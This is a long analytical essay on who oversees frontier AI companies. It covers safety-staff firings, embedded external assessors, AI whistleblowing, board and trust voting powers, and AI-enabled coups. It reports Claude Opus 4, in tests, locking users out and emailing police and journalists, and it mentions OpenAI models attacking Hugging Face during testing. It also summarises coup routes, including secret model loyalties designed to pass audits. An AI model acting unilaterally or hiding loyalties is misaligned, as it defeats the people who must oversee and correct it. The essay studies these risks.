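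Korbak said that OpenAI had given the reason for the firing only verbally, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said the company had objected to her access to an executive's e-mail, access that she had received for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

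OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished people for misconduct or for being inconveniently frank. The three former employees wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true in either case, because staff who don't know which conversation was punished will avoid all of them. A written list of what employees may tell an outside assessor would reduce this fear. The law may not protect employees who speak to a private assessor such as METR, which is not among the recipients that SB 53 names.

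### Outside assessors with inside access

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work in their offices. A worried employee could talk to these researchers, who understand the technology and have no stake in the company. Whether that is possible depends on whom the researchers may speak to and what they may publish.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it would give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

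Those redactions can be extensive. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them rested on redacted evidence.

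A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to supply the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The concern about rivals is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting a few security-cleared officials read the full text on its premises.

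OpenAI named its programme's four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

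Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

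Transluce has six weeks and access to a handful of models for its assessment pilot with OpenAI, and takes no payment from the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore not see even redacted results for those models. Such models can still do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed. However, the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it.

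Sam Altman promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

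The most important restriction for a lone insider is that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive discussion. The rule protects trade secrets, but it also prevents an employee from using Apollo as a confidential channel. OpenAI could fix this by letting any employee speak privately to one named assessor, who could pass the concern to the Safety and Security Committee without naming the employee.

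### When the insider is an AI model

An AI model that writes a company's code or reads its e-mail has an insider's access and may come across fraud or a hidden safety failure. In tests Anthropic published in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or e-mailed journalists and police when it found apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing. The testers had given it broad access to a computer and told it to act boldly.

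Anthropic has since told Claude to treat reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation as essentially ruled out for now. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, Claude can instead raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. Anthropic accepts that unauthorised reporting could be justified in principle, but it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

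The constitution also explains why Claude should be more cautious than a human employee who sees the same evidence. Claude often cannot verify what it reads or pause to consult a colleague, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so one mistaken judgement can recur in thousands of conversations.

Even an accurate model can send mostly false reports when serious wrongdoing is rare. Suppose a model handles ten million work sessions a day, of which 100 involve serious wrongdoing. It detects 90 of those but raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 innocent sessions. It would send about 10,000 false reports a day, and fewer than 1% of its reports would be right. If it raised a false alarm in only one of every 100,000 innocent sessions, nearly half its reports would be right, and human reviewers could check all 190 or so each day.

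Microsoft puts more weight on obedience to human control. Its September 2026 draft code of conduct ranks that control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

There is a serious case for letting AI models report. People who planned fraud or an illegal seizure of power have usually needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse or alert the authorities. If models replace those helpers and never report anything, leaders will face one fewer check. Anthropic's constitution addresses part of this problem by directing Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power. But refusing doesn't alert anyone else, and the leader can try another model.

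A designated channel would let a model report a concern without deciding alone what happens next. The constitution already allows Claude to use one if someone with the authority to do so has approved it for that kind of concern. There is some evidence that giving models other options reduces drastic behaviour. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) found that models in simulated workplaces reported wrongdoing to outsiders less often when they had more tools and a clear workflow to follow. An AI company could send reports from this channel to its safety committee as well as its managers, so that the people a model accuses can't simply delete them.

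## Who can release, stop or remove at the AI companies today?

An alarm from a person or an AI model has to reach someone who can act on it. In December 2026, the people with that power at the leading AI companies range from trustees who own no shares to founders whom nobody can outvote.

The table shows who holds the main powers. We assume that a board decides by simple majority unless its company has announced another rule. "Management" means the chief executive and the executives below them.

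| Company | Release a model | Halt a release | Remove the chief executive | Replace the overseers | Change the basic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Management, unless the board intervenes | Management or a board majority | Four of seven directors, if all attend | Trustees choose trustees by majority; the trust elects four directors and the founders' share decides three | Board and founders' share together; founders and employees can overrule the trust |
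| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated alternative | Chief executive, or the Safety and Security Committee | Majority of the company's board | The foundation appoints and removes every company director | The foundation, with notice to the attorneys general |
| Meta | Management | Management or the board | Board majority, but Mark Zuckerberg can replace the directors | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of votes | No shareholder vote passes without Zuckerberg |
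| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Management | Management or the board | The board, which Elon Musk can control | Musk | Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Management, after internal safety reviews | Management, or its parent company Alphabet | Alphabet's management, for the head of the lab | Alphabet's founders, if they vote together | Alphabet's founders, if they vote together |

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its majority on the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, under the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the seven directors and a general shareholder vote elects the other three.

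The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Its chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

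A majority is three votes, whether counted from the four serving trustees or from all five seats. One rogue trustee therefore cannot force or block an appointment. If the trustees filled the fifth seat, two rogue trustees could not do so either.

Three trustees acting together could do much more. They could decline to renew the fourth trustee's term and fill both empty seats with allies. If the trust elects directors by the same majority, they could also replace all four directors it elects, and the replacements could then dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. No voting threshold on the board would prevent this, as with a founder who appoints four of seven directors.

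Zinner notes that filling one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval. If the approver refused, the trust could fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they may hope to work there. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar favoured the company while a trustee. Still, a trustee who wants an executive job has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer one. Requiring trustees to wait two years after leaving the trust before joining the company would reduce this temptation.

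The trustees' expertise has also changed. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, including Paul Christiano, founder of the AI safety group Alignment Research Center. Only Shah remains of those five, and none of the current four trustees has made a career in AI safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees without technical training can still choose directors who have it, but they will depend more on others to tell them when a model is dangerous.

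The trust can lose its board majority when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the rules in force before the listing, points out that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and that the trust had not named a successor by October. That left six directors, only three of whom the trust had elected. The chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Amodei could therefore have won a vote with the support of his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, and the director elected by investors. The trustees had the right to prevent this at any time by filling the seat.

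### The founders' share

The seven co-founders use their Class F share, which carries 50.1% of general votes, to choose who fills the other three board seats. They hold the share through a company called the Founder LLC. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carried a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, says that a majority of the founders directs the vote, so no founder can control it without at least three others.

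These four need to own very little of the company. Each founder had about 240 million ordinary shares before the listing, and Lichtenberg notes that founders can give away 98% of their shares without losing their say over the Class F vote. Four founders who did so would together hold about 19 million shares, or roughly 0.1% of Anthropic. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which they could do without weakening their control.

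Founders leave the LLC if they quit, die or sell too many shares, or if the others remove them for cause. As founders leave, fewer are needed to direct the vote, from four out of seven to three out of five and two out of three. If the Amodei siblings were among the last three, they could control the majority of general votes. The Class F share expires once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

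If most founders cannot agree, the Class F vote follows the split among Class A holders, which prevents a stalemate and gives outside investors real influence that they otherwise lack. The founders' own Class A shares would count too. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reports that two charities have irrevocably given Amodei the right to vote their Anthropic shares. These extra votes make no difference while the founders agree, but they could help decide a dispute among them.

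The founders cannot use the Class F share to take over the board, because that share doesn't elect the trust's four directors. The trust also cannot rewrite the company's certificate of incorporation by itself. Under Delaware law, most amendments need the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so either the trust's directors, voting on the board, or the founders, voting as shareholders, can block them.

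The same division makes it hard to remove Amodei completely. Four directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he would keep his board seat unless the founders voted him out. His successor would then have to run the company with Amodei on the board and his sister perhaps still chairing it.

Daniela Amodei, the company's president, also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors for that job, but the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. The trustees must notify this committee before appointing a new trustee. The committee has no known veto, but the notice gives Daniela Amodei time to argue against a candidate.

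Once the Class F share expires, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A buyer with most of the voting shares would then need at least two rounds of elections to replace four of seven directors, even if the trust's special share was also gone. The delay would give directors time to resist a hostile buyer, but it would also protect directors who should be removed.

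### Overruling the trust

Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust without the trustees' consent, according to Mowshowitz. Employees take part through their Class E stock, which they lose if they join a rival.

The original override instead required a large enough supermajority of shareholders. When Anthropic announced this "failsafe" in 2023, it gave no percentages but said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic reasoned that it would need to correct an experimental design less often as it gained experience, and that the stakes would then be higher.

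Outsiders could not check these terms for three years. By October 2026 the company's certificate of incorporation contained no override, as loops found. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several share classes. Any way around the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque for this reason. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus.

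The change from shareholders to founders and employees protects the trust from investors who want faster profits. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner, but their shares normally carry no votes.

The new rule is weaker as a check on the founders. Employees work for them and own shares whose value depends on the company's success, so a cautious designer would count the founders and much of the staff as one bloc. At least 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, so even a 90% threshold in a formal staff vote would not have protected the directors who dismissed him.

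Employees may also be right when the trustees are wrong. They know far more about the company's models than a trustee who is a physicist or former central banker and meets the managers occasionally, and they would be among the first to notice if three trustees had fallen under someone else's influence. A secret ballot would make their votes better evidence of what they think, because nobody could punish them for siding with the trust. Requiring the trustees to explain their decision in writing before the vote would also help, since OpenAI's directors lost their staff's support partly because they gave no explanation.

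### Who decides whether to release Claude?

Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but the other accounts suggest that it can do so only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees choose directors and give advice but have no authority over strategy or daily management.

The company must tell the trust in advance about certain steps, including handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops. The trustees could then ask their directors to stop the transfer and replace any who refused. This might work for a deal that takes months to negotiate, but it would be too slow if the company planned to release a dangerous model the next morning.

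The prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over such a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, left deployment decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, another co-founder. Both belonged to the bloc that now controls the Class F share. An independent director in one of the two roles would have been a stronger check.

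According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee had two members in late October: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A committee of two cannot withstand one rogue member, but adding a third member and deciding by two votes would fix this. The full board can also overrule a bad decision by the committee.

### OpenAI's foundation

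OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. Its business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns only 26% of the shares, but it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Microsoft and other investors therefore can't vote out a board that halts a profitable release.

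The Delaware attorney general's announcement of the deal states that the foundation can remove the company's directors, but not what majority of the foundation's board must agree. If a simple majority is enough, that majority can replace the company's whole board and, through the new directors, its chief executive. No shareholder or trustee can reverse the foundation's decision. The attorneys general can go to court if the foundation betrays its charitable purpose, but a lawsuit would take far longer than the five days in which Altman lost and regained his job.

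The foundation and the company are less separate than this suggests, because many people sit on both boards. If the same people hold a majority on each, using the foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors would mostly mean dismissing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. But she doubts that directors who sit on both boards can ignore the prospect of large profits.

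To limit the overlap, the agreements required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, already met that condition. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the foundation in September 2026, a month before the deadline, and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. He and Kolter can question the other directors but cannot outvote them.

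OpenAI's directors also work under a stricter duty than Anthropic's. On safety and security matters, the agreements require OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, instead of balancing interests as they usually would. A director who votes to release a risky model because investors need the revenue would breach that duty. The director could still argue that the revenue pays for safety research, so the rule is less effective against people who hide their motives.

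### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the advisory group cannot veto that decision.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024, so he has no vote when it decides whether to overrule him.

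However, OpenAI can release a model without the committee's approval, so Altman's decision stands if the members are away, divided or poorly informed. OpenAI could require the committee's consent before launching its most capable models. A slow or stubborn committee could then hold back useful models indefinitely, so the rule would need a deadline for the committee to decide.

The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the committee had four members. A majority required three votes, so one rogue member could neither order a halt nor prevent one, but two could prevent it. Kolter was the only member who did not also sit on the company's board at that time. To stop a release the company had been counting on, he would have needed two of its board members to agree.

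The committee's clearest power, halting a release, also comes late in a model's life. The OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during testing, when there was no release to halt. The committee's authority covers safety procedures in general, so it could probably have demanded tighter controls on the tests, but only if someone had told it about the problem in time. But the two employees who warned about weak monitoring wrote to executives.

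### Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind

Meta fails the one-rogue test most plainly. Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, has about 60% of the shareholder votes, according to Webull, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Meta's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them and get the job back.

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, does not have to heed other shareholders. For years the company resisted those who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, Ya Libnan reports. More powerful shareholders might not have prevented the harm, since many might have voted with Zuckerberg anyway while profits were rising.

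SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, went public earlier in 2026 with a structure that concentrated power in Elon Musk. Ya Libnan contrasts this with Anthropic, where seven founders share control. If Musk has most of the votes, he can't be removed from the board without his own votes. The review rules that xAI adopted after the Grok incidents can stop an employee from rewriting the chatbot's instructions at night, but not a chief executive who can change the rules or dismiss the reviewers.

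A serious argument for founder control is that a founder with secure votes can cancel a dangerous product within minutes, without fearing an investor revolt. Some evidence also suggests that investors do well under such founders. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But share prices are a poor measure of safety, and founders of the most promising companies may simply be better able to insist on extra votes. The safety argument holds only while the founder has good judgement, because nobody else can correct a mistake.

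Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no trust or foundation above it. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half of its votes in 2025, but neither held a majority alone. Either would have needed votes from many other shareholders to outvote the other, which makes Alphabet somewhat harder for one person to control than Meta.

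Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case for its safety adequate. The bodies named in the framework are internal councils. Their members work for the company that wants to release the model, and Alphabet's management can overrule or reorganise the councils.

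### Suppliers without votes

A company's suppliers can also make it hard for the company to stop. Zinner reports that seven chip and technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares on 20 November. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on certain financing, which deliveries release further payments and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic.

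A long halt would still be expensive. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from the end of September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's account, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. If a safety halt cut off much of that income, Anthropic would still owe the payments. But it expects to net about $117 billion from selling shares in November, more than enough to cover the year's commitments. For now, then, cost is a weak reason not to hold back a dangerous model for a few weeks.

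### Has an overseer ever halted a release?

AI companies have held models back. OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to selected users. The companies made these decisions, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust ordered them. Anthropic also chose not to build image and video generators, according to its prospectus, but this is weaker evidence of restraint because the stated reason was to save computing power for research and safety work.

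Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether his committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. A committee can influence releases without formally intervening, since managers who expect it to object may fix a model before the committee sees it. But a committee that approves everything would also have no interventions on record, so outsiders cannot tell from such a record whether a committee has any influence.

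Anthropic's listing has made its voting rules easier to examine, although the company blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts it filed, including the revenue targets tied to some of Google's funding. OpenAI's committee publishes much less. It could report each year how many releases it reviewed, how often it demanded changes and how often a member dissented, without helping rivals or revealing how a model works.

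## Should one faction be able to bring the organisation down?

During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts the exchange, and Sutskever later testified that Helen Toner had said something to that effect.

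Small groups still have this kind of power, including any three of Anthropic's trustees and a majority of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A faction can cause a collapse without wanting one, by taking a lawful step that staff, investors or suppliers refuse to accept.

### The case for a power that can destroy

If a company exists to make AI safe for everyone and its directors conclude that its next model will do enormous harm, closing the company may be the right decision. Directors whom investors appoint and pay in shares are unlikely to make that decision. OpenAI warned its early investors that its mission took precedence over profit and told them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Investors who accepted those terms have a weak complaint if the directors act on them. Employees and users have a stronger one, because nobody asked them to accept the risk.

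Overseers also need some power to do harm if they are to deter anyone. A chief executive whose overseers can only write a critical report has little reason to tell them bad news. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a blog post written when shareholders could still override the trust, points out that a threat can work without being carried out. Trustees who knew that investors could abolish the trust might never do anything investors disliked.

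Readers of the post disagreed about whether OpenAI's board had been powerless too. One thought Altman's dismissal could have succeeded under slightly different circumstances, because for days afterwards prediction markets put the chance of his quick return well below 90%, and often below half. Another replied that traders may not have known how strong Microsoft's position was. The second reader's argument is more convincing, because the odds reflected what outsiders knew rather than what the directors could have achieved.

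The most dangerous insider may be the leader, who can usually overrule or dismiss everyone below. Toner and Tasha McCauley made this case against Altman in The Economist in May 2024, writing that his long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures, and that senior managers had privately brought them serious concerns. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they defended his dismissal by citing the board's duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission". Both later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

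However, Toner and McCauley called for government regulation rather than more destructive power for boards. They had joined OpenAI's board hoping that its structure could be a model for others. Although that board had about as much formal power as any board can have, they left believing that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit.

The directors also could have let OpenAI collapse when nearly all the staff threatened to leave, but they reinstated Altman instead. *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* argues that this showed they preferred to preserve the company. That choice is to their credit if they saw no immediate danger, but it also showed future chief executives that a board that could destroy the company may back down.

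### The case against

Fried and Reiter call people like OpenAI's directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning overseers who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually argue that such guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, harming investors and setting back their own mission.

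Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. Disputes stayed private for about two decades. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. A faction that can do expensive damage can also demand money for holding back, and Fried and Reiter accuse the directors of using their power to obtain money for recipients they favoured.

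The directors also fared badly. Unilever moved its ice cream business into a separate company in 2025, and the new owner introduced a nine-year term limit that made the chair and two other directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct. Former directors are challenging these changes in court.

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI followed the same pattern. The directors endangered the investors' whole stake, Altman stayed, and some of the most safety-minded people left, including Sutskever and Murati, who each founded a competing company.

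The comparison has weaknesses. Fried and Reiter admit that two cases cannot show how often such boards fail. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so he might have left anyway. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, is also devoted to safety. Selling ice cream carries no risk of catastrophe that could justify heavy losses. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, though the paper discloses this.

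Anthropic's stock-market listing has since complicated Fried and Reiter's argument. In May 2026, they thought Anthropic's trustees less dangerous to investors than OpenAI's directors, because a supermajority of shareholders could remove the trustees. They predicted that few companies would choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. By November, the power to overrule the trust had passed to Anthropic's founders and employees, but outside investors still bought the shares. Their willingness to buy in a booming market doesn't show how they would react if the trust halted the company's best-selling model.

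OpenAI's later board defended Altman but did not dispute that a board should ever have such power. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied to Toner and McCauley in The Economist that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. This is weak evidence of how he had treated the previous board, since a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has a strong reason to keep the new directors informed. The Star reports that OpenAI's board agreed with its two critics that AI needs effective regulation.

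### Would the danger just move to a rival?

Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff within three days of Altman's dismissal, and it already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. If OpenAI had collapsed, much of its work would have continued elsewhere under managers its board did not oversee.

A collapse would still reduce the danger only if the share of the work that moves to a rival, multiplied by the rival's riskiness relative to the original company, is less than one. This assumes that risk moves in proportion to the work, adjusted for how careful the rival is. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees (91%) signed the letter threatening to leave. If the same share of the work had moved to Microsoft, the collapse would have increased the danger as long as Microsoft was more than about 10% riskier than OpenAI. Microsoft would have had to be more than three times as risky if only a third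 of the work had moved.

The calculation leaves out delay. Researchers who change employers lose months rebuilding their tools, and regulators or safety researchers could use that time. The calculation also leaves out the harm to employees and users, which occurs even if the overall danger falls.

Fried and Reiter also argue that guardians at one or two companies will do little good if unguarded rivals rush to take up each project those companies abandon. They note that competition has already changed Anthropic's policy. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

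### Tallarita's answer: leave it to governments

The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita thinks good corporate governance can help during a transition but is no long-term substitute for government control of catastrophic risks. In a Harvard Business Review article published weeks after the OpenAI crisis, he argued that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" when companies need so much cash. He also warned, according to the governance magazine Board Agenda, that if AI becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug".

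A faction may be able to ruin one company without stopping a dangerous technology, because staff and customers can take the same work elsewhere. A government can stop every company in its territory at once, which leaves staff and customers fewer places to go.

Governments have their own weaknesses. Fried and Reiter cite a later article in which Tallarita observed that state attorneys general, who usually enforce the duties of non-profit directors, are too busy and short-staffed to do it properly. The same officials are meant to make sure that OpenAI's foundation keeps to its mission. Governments can also push the other way, as the Trump administration did in November 2026 when it pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. Tallarita's argument is strongest as a reason to build public oversight quickly, but it leaves open what a board should do if it discovers a serious danger before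 that oversight exists. In November 2026 he was still discussing how to make safety commitments last when they conflict with profit, in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast with the law professor Kevin Frazier.

### A leader who no longer needs staff

OpenAI's employees were able to get Altman reinstated because the company could not run without them. The same dependence restrains leaders, because their staff can refuse orders, resign or tell the authorities.

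Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems could do these people's work, a very small group, or one person, might seize power without anyone else's support, even in an established democracy. They think heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try.

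They describe three routes to such a takeover. In the first, a leader replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. In the second, someone builds secret loyalties into AI systems, which behave normally in tests and later serve that person. Because AI systems help to build their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems that armies use. In the third, a few people inside a company or government get sole use of AI that far exceeds human experts at hacking, planning or designing weapons, and use it to gain power before anyone else knows what it can do.

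Refusals have sometimes helped stop leaders, but they don't always work. The plotters who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 failed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and a military court sent him to prison. A refusal stops a leader only if replacements are scarce, and AI could supply many of them.

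Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to make and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Each safeguard for companies has a gap. Training a model to refuse illegitimate orders, as Anthropic now tries to do with Claude, works only until someone who controls the training produces a version that doesn't refuse, so companies also need a rule that nobody can change a model's training alone. An audit may miss a hidden loyalty in a model if the person who put it there designed it to pass audits. Sharing a powerful system prevents any one faction from having a monopoly, but it also increases the number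 of people who can misuse the system alone, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Sharing it with a few organisations that monitor one another would be safer than sharing it widely.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a later paper by Ferreira and Li (2026), raises a milder version of the same worry. In its economic model, a chief executive who can get private advice from AI needs the directors' advice less, and so has less reason to share information with them. Companies respond by making boards less independent to restore the flow of information, but these boards monitor less closely and dismiss fewer chief executives. Giving directors their own AI only partly offsets this harm. The model has not been tested against data from real boards, but it does not assume a coup or superhuman AI.

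A leader with an AI workforce might not be secure, because they would have to trust the AI systems completely, and few people would be left to notice if the systems began to pursue their own aims. This makes a human takeover less certain to succeed, but the attempt would be no safer for everyone else.

Replacing staff with AI could make it either easier or harder for a board to dismiss a chief executive. If AI had done most of OpenAI's work in 2023, the employees' letter would have been a much weaker threat, and the directors' decision might have lasted. But if the AI systems had taken their orders from Altman's account, he could have kept running the company after the board dismissed him. Before dismissing a chief executive, directors should make sure that someone else can revoke that executive's access.

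### Five middle courses

An institution can keep the power to remove a leader while making the company less likely to collapse when it uses that power. In the table, the action is the leader's removal, so "wrongful action" means removing a leader who should stay, and "wrongful blocking" means keeping one who should go.

| Measure | Error it mainly reduces | Error it can increase | Where something similar has been used |
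|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions short of dismissal | Wrongful action | Wrongful blocking, if mild penalties replace a necessary dismissal | Wells Fargo, 2016; Tesla, 2018 |
| A successor named in advance | Wrongful blocking | Wrongful action, because removal becomes easier | McDonald's, 2004 |
| A cooling-off period | Wrongful action | Wrongful blocking, if the leader uses the time to fight back | British company law; the German parliament |
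| An outside arbiter | Wrongful action | Wrongful blocking, through delay or political pressure | American bank regulation |
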